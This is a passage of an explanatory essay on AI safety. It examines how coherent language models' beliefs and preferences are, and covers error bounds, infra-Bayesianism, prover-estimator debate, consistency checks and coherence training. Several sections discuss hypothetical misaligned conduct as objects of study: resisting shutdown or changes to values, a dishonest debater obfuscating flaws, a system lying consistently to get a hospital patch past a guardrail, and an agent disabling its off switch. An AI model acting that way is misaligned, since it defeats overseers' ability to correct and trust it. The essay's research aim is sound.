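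Irrelevant details may partly determine which ranking a model uses. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models were coherent about the economic content of a choice but still responded to features that should make no difference. Andrews also describes work by Tak and colleagues, who found widespread violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, though fewer in models that reasoned for longer. Andrews adds that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) observed that intransitive models can be exploited directly with money pumps.

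A model's beliefs may become more coherent without its preferences doing the same. *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a 2026 working paper, found that more advanced models often answer questions about beliefs rationally, while their answers about preferences become more like those of people. Andrews found no study that tests whether a model's choices fit a single probability distribution and a single utility function together, as a proof about an expected utility maximizer assumes.

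### Does incoherence make a system safer?

An incoherent AI may be less dangerous in some ways, because an agent without stable goals is less likely to carry out a long plan to keep itself running. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models, whose preferences were more coherent, were also more opposed to future changes in their values. They stress that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. Scale could also affect both properties separately. Thornley's theorems imply that an agent that reliably leaves its shutdown button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions.

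But it matters which condition the agent violates. Thornley wants one specific gap in otherwise orderly preferences, so that engineers can predict what the agent will do about its button. They can't make that prediction if the incoherence is accidental. If an agent's preference about shutdown depends on which of several rankings a prompt brings out, it may accept shutdown in every test and then resist it when someone words the request differently. Ajayi and colleagues argue that this makes an agent hard to trust, because its choice in one situation doesn't reliably predict its choice in the next.

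Exploitability isn't much of a safeguard either. An agent's overseers could use cycles in its preferences to steer it away from harm, but anyone else who talks to it could use them to do the opposite.

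## Can safety be proved without assuming coherent beliefs?

Researchers can prove useful things about systems with incoherent beliefs, but each method gives something up. A theorem can allow for a small amount of incoherence, if someone can show that the amount really is small. An agent can use many probability distributions instead of one, which makes it more cautious. Or designers can accept wrong probabilities as long as no opponent of similar ability can find the errors, which supports claims about average behaviour but not about any single decision. (Logical induction also asks for less, but promises coherence only in the long run.)

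### Allowing for a small error

The most direct approach is to keep the original theorem and add an error term. Credences are within ε of coherence if some probability distribution P differs from each of them by at most ε. Andrews and Sarkar measured this distance in language models. An expected utility calculated from such credences differs from the one calculated from P by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the outcomes' utilities.

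In the hotel example, suppose Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the booking, which is worth 45 on average if she does and −5 if she doesn't. Under P, deferring is better than booking by 0.5. An error of ε in Rob's credence can make booking look up to 50ε better than it is. If Rob evaluates deferring with a separately calculated credence, an error there can also make deferring look up to 45ε worse. Rob is therefore guaranteed to defer if 95ε is less than 0.5, which requires ε to be below about half a percentage point. The limit is about two percentage points if Rob is 60% sure, and about 0.05 points if Rob is 99% sure.

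Andrews and Sarkar's most coherent model was 0.2 points from coherence on average. That would be close enough in the 90% case but not in the 99% case. A guarantee also requires a maximum distance, which can't be calculated from an average.

A guardrail can use ε as its safety margin in the same way. However, P is only a distribution close to the system's credences, and it may be badly wrong about the world.

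### Is it always better to be closer to coherence?

If small errors are tolerable, engineers might try to move a system's credences closer to coherence. The philosopher Julia Staffel argues that moving them directly towards the nearest coherent credences makes them more accurate whatever the facts are, and reduces the guaranteed loss a bookmaker can impose on the system. Konek shows in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* that the same move can lead to worse decisions.

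In Konek's example, Joshua knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads. He has credence 0.2 in heads but also 0.2 in tails. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. Now he must choose between two bets:

| | Heads | Tails | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Bet G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

Bet G looks better to anyone whose credence in heads is below one third, so Joshua's credence of 0.2 leads him to the right choice. If he moves it towards 0.5, he switches to F once it passes one third, even though his credences are becoming more coherent. He would do better to leave heads at 0.2 and raise tails to 0.8. If he goes halfway in either direction, a bookmaker can guarantee the same profit against him, but his expected squared error is 0.41 if he raises only tails and 0.545 if he moves both credences towards 0.5.

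A similar repair could make a guardrail less safe. Suppose a model gives harm a probability of 1.2% and no harm a probability of 99.4%. The nearest coherent pair is 0.9% and 99.1%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would approve an action it had blocked before the repair. If 1.2% was the better estimate, the repair has made the guardrail less accurate. Engineers therefore need evidence about which number is wrong.

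Konek offers a better measure of how well credences guide action. It averages, over many decisions, how far the actions they recommend fall short of the best ones. By this measure, as with accuracy, for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set always does better. Some way of moving towards coherence also improves both guidance and accuracy, if the measures of the two are similar enough. But the average covers decisions with many different thresholds, and a guardrail may have only one.

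New evidence can also change which of two systems is more coherent. In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic describes two agents with incoherent opinions about a coin's bias. They toss the coin once and update by a version of Bayes' rule. The agent that was more coherent before the toss remains so if the coin lands heads, but becomes the less coherent one if it lands tails.

The file assistant shows how this could happen. In its table, the "yes" entries sum to 0.5 and so do the "no" entries. Suppose program A reports 0.58 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no", while program B reports 0.5 for "yes" and 0.6 for "no". Program A is closer to coherence. But if each program updates on an answer by dividing that answer's entries by the figure it reported for that answer, then after a "yes" A's credences sum to 0.86 and B's sum to 1.

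For a system that keeps learning, a safety theorem needs both a bound on incoherence before the evidence arrives and an updating rule that keeps the error small. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) extends the betting argument for conditionalization to give a target that updating plans can meet whether or not the agent starts out coherent.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism replaces the single probability distribution with a credal set. It grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda and is mainly meant to handle failures of realizability. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to the theory, argues that such failures are unavoidable because an agent can't fully specify a hypothesis more complex than itself, and the world contains the agent, its hardware and other agents.

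On Dawid's alternating sequence, a forecaster with the wrong hypotheses still looked calibrated overall. The same forecaster does worse on a less regular sequence, in which a coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. It uses Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r heads in n tosses. This is 6/9 after the run of four heads, just before eight tails, and 6/17 after those eight tails, just before sixteen heads. At the end of every long run, the forecaster gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that just came up, and it wrongly favors that side for roughly the first third of the next run. Each run is twice as long as the last, so the mistakes last longer each time.

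A credal set lets an agent describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, the set could contain every distribution in which the even-numbered coin tosses land heads, with no restriction on the odd-numbered ones. The agent then judges each action by its worst expected value over the set. This wouldn't help the agent predict the odd-numbered tosses, but it would stop the agent from betting on them at even odds.

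The introduction illustrates the advantage with a bet. There are two yes-or-no questions, and the four combinations of answers are equally likely. A powerful predictor called Omega chooses which question to ask. The player can bet on "yes", bet on "no" or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

Bob is a Bayesian with a single joint distribution over the answers and Omega's choice. Whichever question he hears, he must give at least one answer a probability of one half or more. Betting on that answer seems to be worth at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05, so he bets. But Omega knows the answers and can predict Bob's bets. Only a quarter of the time would Bob be right about both questions. In all other cases Omega asks one that he will get wrong, so his true expected value is

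0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that contains every joint distribution Bob might have held. Whatever bets she plans, the set includes a distribution in which Omega's choice works against them and she expects to lose 47.5 cents. Declining is worth 0 under every distribution, so she declines.

The introduction calls this a Dutch book. Bob wins a quarter of the time, so it isn't a sure loss in de Finetti's sense, but he will lose steadily if the game continues. He could protect himself by adopting the odd belief that his bet influences the true answer. A Bayesian who correctly modelled Omega would also decline the bet. But Omega has a perfect model of Bob, so Bob would need a perfect model of himself to have one of Omega.

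A commenter objected that an agent may not need to simulate a complicated process to learn about it. Suppose an unknown function calculates either the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other, or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are hard to compute in general, but a learner can tell them apart by testing the function on a network of n points that are all connected to each other, because the first function returns n and the second returns 1. Another commenter replied that such cases are contrived, and that no practical set of hypotheses is likely to include an exact description of the universe. That reply seems right about the physical world, but the example shows that complexity alone doesn't prevent learning.

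Ingrid's caution keeps her safe, but it also makes her decline good bets. If an ordinary quizmaster chose the questions by tossing a coin, betting would be worth 5 cents, but with the same credal set she would still decline. A larger set is more likely to include the true environment, but it also leads the agent to reject more actions that would have been useful. The designers still have to make sure that the true environment fits at least one of the agent's sets, which is a weaker requirement than realizability but not trivial.

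Good's theorem also no longer applies to the agent, so it may refuse to ask a free question, like Rob when it didn't know which of two words meant "yes". It can avoid this by choosing a complete plan in advance based on each plan's worst case, because one plan is to ask and then ignore the answer, which is no worse than not asking. But it must then stick to its plan even if the plan looks bad once it hears the answer.

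An infra-Bayesian agent also judges which case is worst by its own values, so one with the wrong goal would be cautious about the wrong things.

### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate doesn't require an AI's probabilities to be correct or to express its beliefs. It is a method for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge. In the original form of AI debate, two systems break a claim into smaller ones until a person can judge one of them directly.

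A dishonest debater can exploit this by hiding a flaw where nobody can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a number that is the product of two huge primes. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. The opponent can quickly check that the number isn't prime, but can't find a factor and so doesn't know which range to challenge. This is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

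The new protocol gives the two systems different jobs:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states the probability that the true answer is "yes".
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted program draws one combination using those probabilities and works out what it implies about the claim. The prover gains if the earlier probability was wrong in the direction it named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.
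5. The prover picks a subclaim to debate next. The process repeats until a person judges the final claim.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The estimator's probabilities form a distribution within each round, but they don't have to be consistent from one round to the next. The prover can gain from an inconsistency only if it can predict the inconsistency's direction.

Suppose a false argument has ten subclaims, and neither system knows which one is false. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, and a person judges the subclaim. The prover gains 0.1 if it is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The estimator doesn't need to find the flaw, because the prover has to find an error.

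Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator exists for any prover. They start by giving every combination of subclaims the same probability. If the prover has a test that distinguishes these probabilities from the truth by more than a small margin δ, on average over the questions, they adjust the probabilities to defeat that test, and they repeat this until no such test remains. For q subclaims, this takes at most on the order of 2^q/δ² adjustments. The estimator can then reproduce the result by running the prover's own tests, so it needs only a limited multiple of the prover's computing power.

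That multiple can still be large because it includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. Nobody can carry out the adjustments, because each one requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

### Why stability matters for usefulness but not for safety

The protocol must also let an honest prover win. To ensure this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the prover to know the answer to every subclaim and to have a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in each subclaim's probability change the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε.

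For example, suppose a true claim depends on twelve steps, all correct. A dishonest estimator could say that exactly one step is wrong, and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. This implies that the claim is certainly false, but the estimator is off by only 1/12 on each step, so the prover has no large error to point to in this argument, which has a ρ of 12.

Now suppose the claim is that most of twelve studies support a drug, and eight of them do. To overturn that majority, the estimator has to cast doubt on at least two of the eight at once, so it must be off by at least one quarter on some study, and ρ is only 4.

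In a debate with d levels of subclaims, an honest prover can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average. With three levels, this is 1/256 for the studies and 1/20,736 for the twelve steps. A prover that answers correctly only a fraction f of the time earns at most f/ρ^(d+1) plus an error that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. If that error is small enough, an honest prover earns the most on average.

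The upper limit on a dishonest prover's reward holds whether or not its argument is stable. The estimator can win against an unstable argument by assigning low probabilities, even if the argument is correct. Because the protocol can't distinguish correct unstable arguments from incorrect ones, it rejects both, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

The 2025 version of the main theorem mistakenly defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones. Three of the paper's authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

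In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, but that it is unclear how often this happens in practice. Beth Barnes, who first described the obfuscated arguments problem, commented that stability excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that depends on every step. She had always seen the challenge as telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and anyone can be safe by ignoring both. This is a fair criticism of the protocol's usefulness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the protocol for the rest.

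Geoffrey Irving added in the same discussion that the debaters must have similar abilities. A much stronger prover could use arguments the estimator can't defend against. He also accepted that systematic bias in the human judges could break the guarantee. The protocol therefore replaces assumptions about one system's beliefs with assumptions about two systems, their training and the people who judge them.

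*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first training test of the protocol, using Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long passages. The estimator's probabilities didn't reliably become more accurate, and the smallest model's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover barely changed its behaviour, and its subclaims often had little to do with the original claim. Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. The models were very small by current standards, and the experiment didn't test deliberately obfuscated arguments. The results do show that ordinary training can fail to reach a good equilibrium even when one exists.

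### Estimators that can't predict their own errors

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (2024) apply a related idea to a single reasoner in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. They propose that a good estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, which don't have to be proofs, and returns a best guess at Y's value, written G(Y | Π).

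Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without further information, each digit should average 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 returns it to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

Before seeing the extra proofs, the estimator should expect them to make no difference on average. If Π′ is part of Π, this means that

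G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

This is the martingale property applied to arguments instead of observations. Christiano and colleagues also require that the error in one estimate be uncorrelated with the estimator's other estimates. Otherwise, the estimator could use those estimates to correct the error.

These conditions don't require logical omniscience. The estimator must estimate the constant 2 as 2, but it doesn't have to know that 2 × 2 is 4 until an argument shows it. Its estimate of a sum must, however, equal the sum of its estimates, so if Y is 1 when a statement is true and 0 when it is false, the estimates of Y and 1 − Y always sum to 1. The estimator can therefore avoid simple contradictions while remaining uncertain about mathematics.

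This is hard to turn into a working standard. An estimator could satisfy the equation by treating questions about its own output as a special case, so Christiano and colleagues also consider a condition that an outsider can check. It requires that errors average zero over a known distribution of expressions and are uncorrelated with chosen predictors. Even this can be too demanding. For one problem about products of correlated random variables, they prove that computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a 3-SAT problem. Approximate versions are feasible under some assumptions. They hope such estimators could eventually help people understand what neural networks do, but the paper doesn't provide a safety guarantee.

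### Choosing between the approaches

The hospital patch shows how the three approaches to guaranteeing safety differ. The guardrail's limit was a 1% risk of harm. The Predictor estimated the risk at 0.9% when asked directly and at 1.2% when it split the question into cases.

| Approach | What happens to the patch | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Error term of 0.3 points | Blocked, because 0.9% is above 0.7% | The true error is larger than 0.3 points |
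| Credal set containing both answers | Blocked, because the worst case is 1.2% | Every distribution in the set underestimates the risk |
| Prover-estimator debate | No guarantee for this patch | Training fails, or this patch is an exception |

The first two approaches apply to individual decisions, so they suit irreversible actions. Both need someone to establish a limit on how wrong the system could be, and both will block some harmless patches. Debate needs no such limit, but its theorem concerns averages over a distribution of questions, so it is better suited to training a system on many patches whose failures engineers can repair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that future work will combine their protocol with features of other methods, including the Bayesian structure of Scientist AI.

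## Can incoherence be detected or trained away, and would that help?

Engineers can detect incoherence without knowing any of the right answers, and training can greatly reduce it, at least in small models. Neither makes a system's beliefs true. Greater coherence mostly helps in a guardrail that only answers questions, but it is riskier in an agent that may have the wrong aims.

### Consistency checks as alarms

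A consistency check tests whether a system's answers to logically linked questions fit together. A large mismatch proves that at least one answer is wrong, but it doesn't show which one.

Coherence checks work even on questions that nobody can settle yet. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 checks from questions about events up to 2028. Andrews and Sarkar asked about a stock's return on a single day in two, five or ten years. By betting against the answers, a bettor could guarantee a profit of 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar, compared with 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B's next-day forecasts.

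Incoherence can also show where a model is ignorant. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) compared small models' answers to statements, their negations and their paraphrases. A bettor's typical guaranteed profit against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was zero on capital cities, but 0.43 on mountain heights and 0.48 on river lengths. The maximum is 0.5, which a model reaches if it is certain of both a statement and its negation.

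Some useless systems pass these checks. If a forecaster answers 50% to everything, its probabilities for a statement and its negation sum to 1, and they satisfy the law of total probability because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. It fails only when someone asks about combinations of events. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) calls coherence vacuous when a model achieves it by avoiding definite answers. Overconfidence can also look like coherence. Dragonevskiy found that the Qwen model was close to certain in nearly all its answers, which probably explains part of its low overall incoherence.

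Coherence checks don't detect a system that is consistently wrong or one that lies consistently. Suppose a system knows that a software patch will wipe a hospital's records, but answers every question as it would if it had learned that the patch was harmless. If its real credences are coherent, its answers are too, because conditionalizing on a falsehood still produces a probability distribution. A check can catch the lie only if the system fails to adjust its answers to related questions.

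### Repairing the answers

Averaging a model's repeated answers to each question is the simplest repair. The averaged answers can't be more incoherent than the individual answers are on average, but averaging removes only the random part of the incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar found that it helped GPT-OSS-120B only slightly, because the model nearly always gave the same answer.

Engineers can also replace a set of incoherent answers with the nearest coherent set. If "nearest" means the smallest sum of squared changes, this always lowers the total squared error, but it can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a model gives a true statement a probability of 0.55 in one wording and 0.25 in another. Moving both to 0.40 lowers the total squared error from 0.765 to 0.72, but it also moves the first answer to the wrong side of 50%.

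Dragonevskiy tested a repair of this kind on 412 factual statements. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% where it reconciled statements with their negations, and fell from 50.0% to 46.8% where it reconciled paraphrases. (The test minimized the largest change instead of the squared changes, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.)

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generates related questions, answers them, and adjusts its original forecast to be more consistent with those answers. This doesn't guarantee consistency, even on the check it uses. If three successive paraphrases of a question get probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the forecaster moves the first to about 0.55 and the second to about 0.65, so they still disagree. Repeating the process with GPT-4o-mini made the forecasts more consistent on the checks it used, but didn't reliably make them more consistent on other checks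 or more accurate.

A model may instead represent coherent probabilities internally but distort them when it writes them down. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, tested this with questions about dice. They took the activations that a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model computed just before answering, and trained a second network to compress them into ten numbers. The training required that flipping the sign of the first number turn the description of an event into that of its opposite. They read this number as log-odds, because log-odds of z and −z correspond to probabilities that sum to 1.

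On new questions, the sum of the model's stated probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from 1 by 0.137 on average, compared with 0.038 for the recovered probabilities. The recovered probabilities were no more accurate, however, and dividing each stated probability by the pair's total reduced the gap to 0.002 without a second network. Asking about the two events together and letting the model reason first improved both coherence and accuracy. This is a simple fix when engineers know which questions belong together.

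### Training for coherence

Dragonevskiy gives a reason to expect that training a model to imitate text will leave it incoherent. Suppose half the authors in a training set say that a drug works and half say that it doesn't. 80% of the first group write formally, and 80% of the second write informally. A perfect imitator will give the drug an 80% chance of working when someone asks in formal language and a 20% chance when someone asks informally. A bettor can buy a $1 bet on the drug for 20 cents, sell it back for 80 cents, and keep 60 cents whether or not the drug works. More data wouldn't fix this, because it would only make the imitation more exact. The argument applies only to imitation, so later training could remove the problem.

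The proposed remedy is to add the bettor's guaranteed profit to the quantity that training minimizes. In a first experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this cut the typical profit from betting on a statement and its negation from 0.331 to 0.003. But two of the four runs went wrong because the models became coherent either by answering 50% to everything or by giving extreme answers that agreed with each other but had little to do with the facts.

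Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on statements whose truth was known. Over ten runs, the profit from negations fell from 0.282 to 0.0015, and the profit from asking the same question in two formats fell from 0.116 to 0.041. Accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, about the same as the 83.2% without coherence training. The accuracy penalty alone cut the profit from negations to 0.118 but did not reduce the profit from the two formats, so the betting was responsible for that reduction. A second family of models gave similar results. At 7 billion parameters, one run in four collapsed, although other settings later seemed to prevent this.

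These are small models answering questions built from templates, so the numbers are weak evidence about frontier systems. The collapse is more informative because it shows that training for coherence alone can push a model away from the truth. Supplying known answers brought the model back. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using their own measure of guaranteed profit as a training reward, which would presumably also require some known answers.

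A safety proof also needs the system to act on its credences. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, trained six models with between 2 and 12 billion parameters to do this. In one case, the model decides whether to offer support to a student who may drop out of university. The penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to help a student who then drops out, so the model should offer support if its credence that the student will drop out is at least 100/1,100, or about 9%. The researchers first asked the model for its credence without mentioning the penalties. They then trained it to keep that credence when it saw the penalties, and to choose accordingly.

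Before training, when the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the credence they stated in the same response. Mentioning the costs also shifted their credences by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain. Training them to answer directly reduced that shift to between 2 and 12 points. Training them to reason through the costs reduced contradictory decisions to below 2% in three of the models, on the kinds of problem used in training.

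The skill transferred well to new subjects but poorly to new ways of describing the payoffs. On unfamiliar kinds of payoff, three of the models that had learned to reason through the payoffs did worse than their untrained versions did when prompted to reason. The training also used each model's own credence as the target, so a model that badly underestimated a risk learned to act on the underestimate.

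Yamin and colleagues sometimes replaced a cost with an irrelevant sentence, so that no decision was justified. Untrained models answering directly identified which costs, if any, were missing in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training for direct answers, the figure was at least 85% for every model. An agent that notices it can't justify a decision could defer to a person. But noticing a missing cost is easier than noticing that it has misunderstood what the person values, because in that case the agent has a cost and the cost is wrong.

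### Coherence as a signal of truth

Some researchers hope to use coherence to find out what a model knows when people can't check its answers. In an early method, contrast-consistent search, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, took a yes-or-no question and recorded a model's activations for the question followed by "yes" and followed by "no". They trained a probe, a simple formula that converts activations into a probability of truth, to minimize

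[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))².

The first term is zero when the probabilities sum to 1. The second penalizes uncertainty, so it is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5 but only 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. Across ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, while the models were right 67.2% of the time when asked directly. When misleading examples in the prompt reduced one model's direct accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, the probe's accuracy did not drop similarly.

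Other features besides truth have this structure. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions fits it perfectly. Let h be 1 when a question has the feature and 0 when it doesn't. A probe with p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h makes both terms zero. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews, the probes' accuracy about the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes had learned the random word instead. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned her opinion. This is worrying for oversight because an AI may well represent what its overseers believe, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

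Internal coherence maximization, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, uses a looser notion of coherence. It searches for the set of true-or-false labels with the highest value of

α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label given all the others) − (number of contradictions),

where the model supplies the probabilities and α sets the balance. Labels score well if they look to the model like examples of a single concept. The researchers then trained models on these labels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the older method for comparison.

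| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximization | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The supplied labels were correct answers in the first two tasks and ordinary human judgements in the third. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it performed as well as an assistant trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

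Logical consistency contributed little to this impressive result. It mainly stopped the search from giving every item the same label. The method relied mostly on the model's associations between labels, which have to include the right concept. When the correct labels depended on the researchers' secret preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that fits this. It treats such methods as choosing the answers with the highest joint probability under the pretrained model, so they can be only as good a guide to truth as the model's prior.

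*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) later reported harder tests of contrast-consistent search, a stand-in for internal coherence maximization that needs less compute, and several other methods. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. After training on computer commands, at least 99% of which were safe, no label-free method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time. The methods were also about as confident about political values as about arithmetic. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could stay hidden until they did serious damage, because people would use these methods on questions whose answers they couldn't check. They didn't test models that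 deliberately interfere with the methods.

### Would more coherence make AI safer?

Coherence training can help by bringing systems closer to what the proofs assume. In the hotel example, a robot that was 90% sure of itself was guaranteed to defer only if it was within half a percentage point of coherence. The models that Dragonevskiy trained with the accuracy penalty were close enough on negations, where they were typically 0.15 points away, but not across question formats, where they were 4 points away on average.

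Coherence would also stop an agent from getting the hospital patch approved by rewording its request. But a coherent guardrail can still give the same wrong answer to every wording. Suppose the patch really carries a 5% risk. Before coherence training, a guardrail might answer 0.5% to one wording and 3% to another, and an engineer would notice the mismatch. After training, it might answer 0.5% to both, leaving the engineer no mismatch to notice. Paleka and colleagues caution that a model could learn to satisfy consistency checks without forecasting any better. Developers should therefore keep some kinds of check out of training and test the guardrail on cases whose outcomes they know.

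For agents, coherent beliefs raise the same worry as coherent preferences, because both make bad aims easier to achieve. Suppose an agent wants to disable its off switch and needs to make ten correct decisions in a row. If it acts against its own beliefs 30% of the time, and these lapses are independent, it succeeds about 3% of the time. If training reduces the lapses to 2% without making the agent's aims any worse, it succeeds about 82% of the time.

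This is a reason to start with systems that only estimate risks, and to be wary of reusing those models as agents. It isn't a strong reason to leave agents incoherent, because the same lapses would spoil an agent's attempts to follow instructions or to stop when asked, and developers have commercial reasons to remove them anyway. Paleka and colleagues mention that training for consistency requires weighing the benefits and drawbacks for safety, but don't say what the drawbacks might be. Neither Dragonevskiy nor Yamin and colleagues tested how their training affects a model with harmful goals. Researchers could test this by giving a model a harmful goal in a sandbox, training it for coherence, and measuring whether it pursues the goal more successfully.
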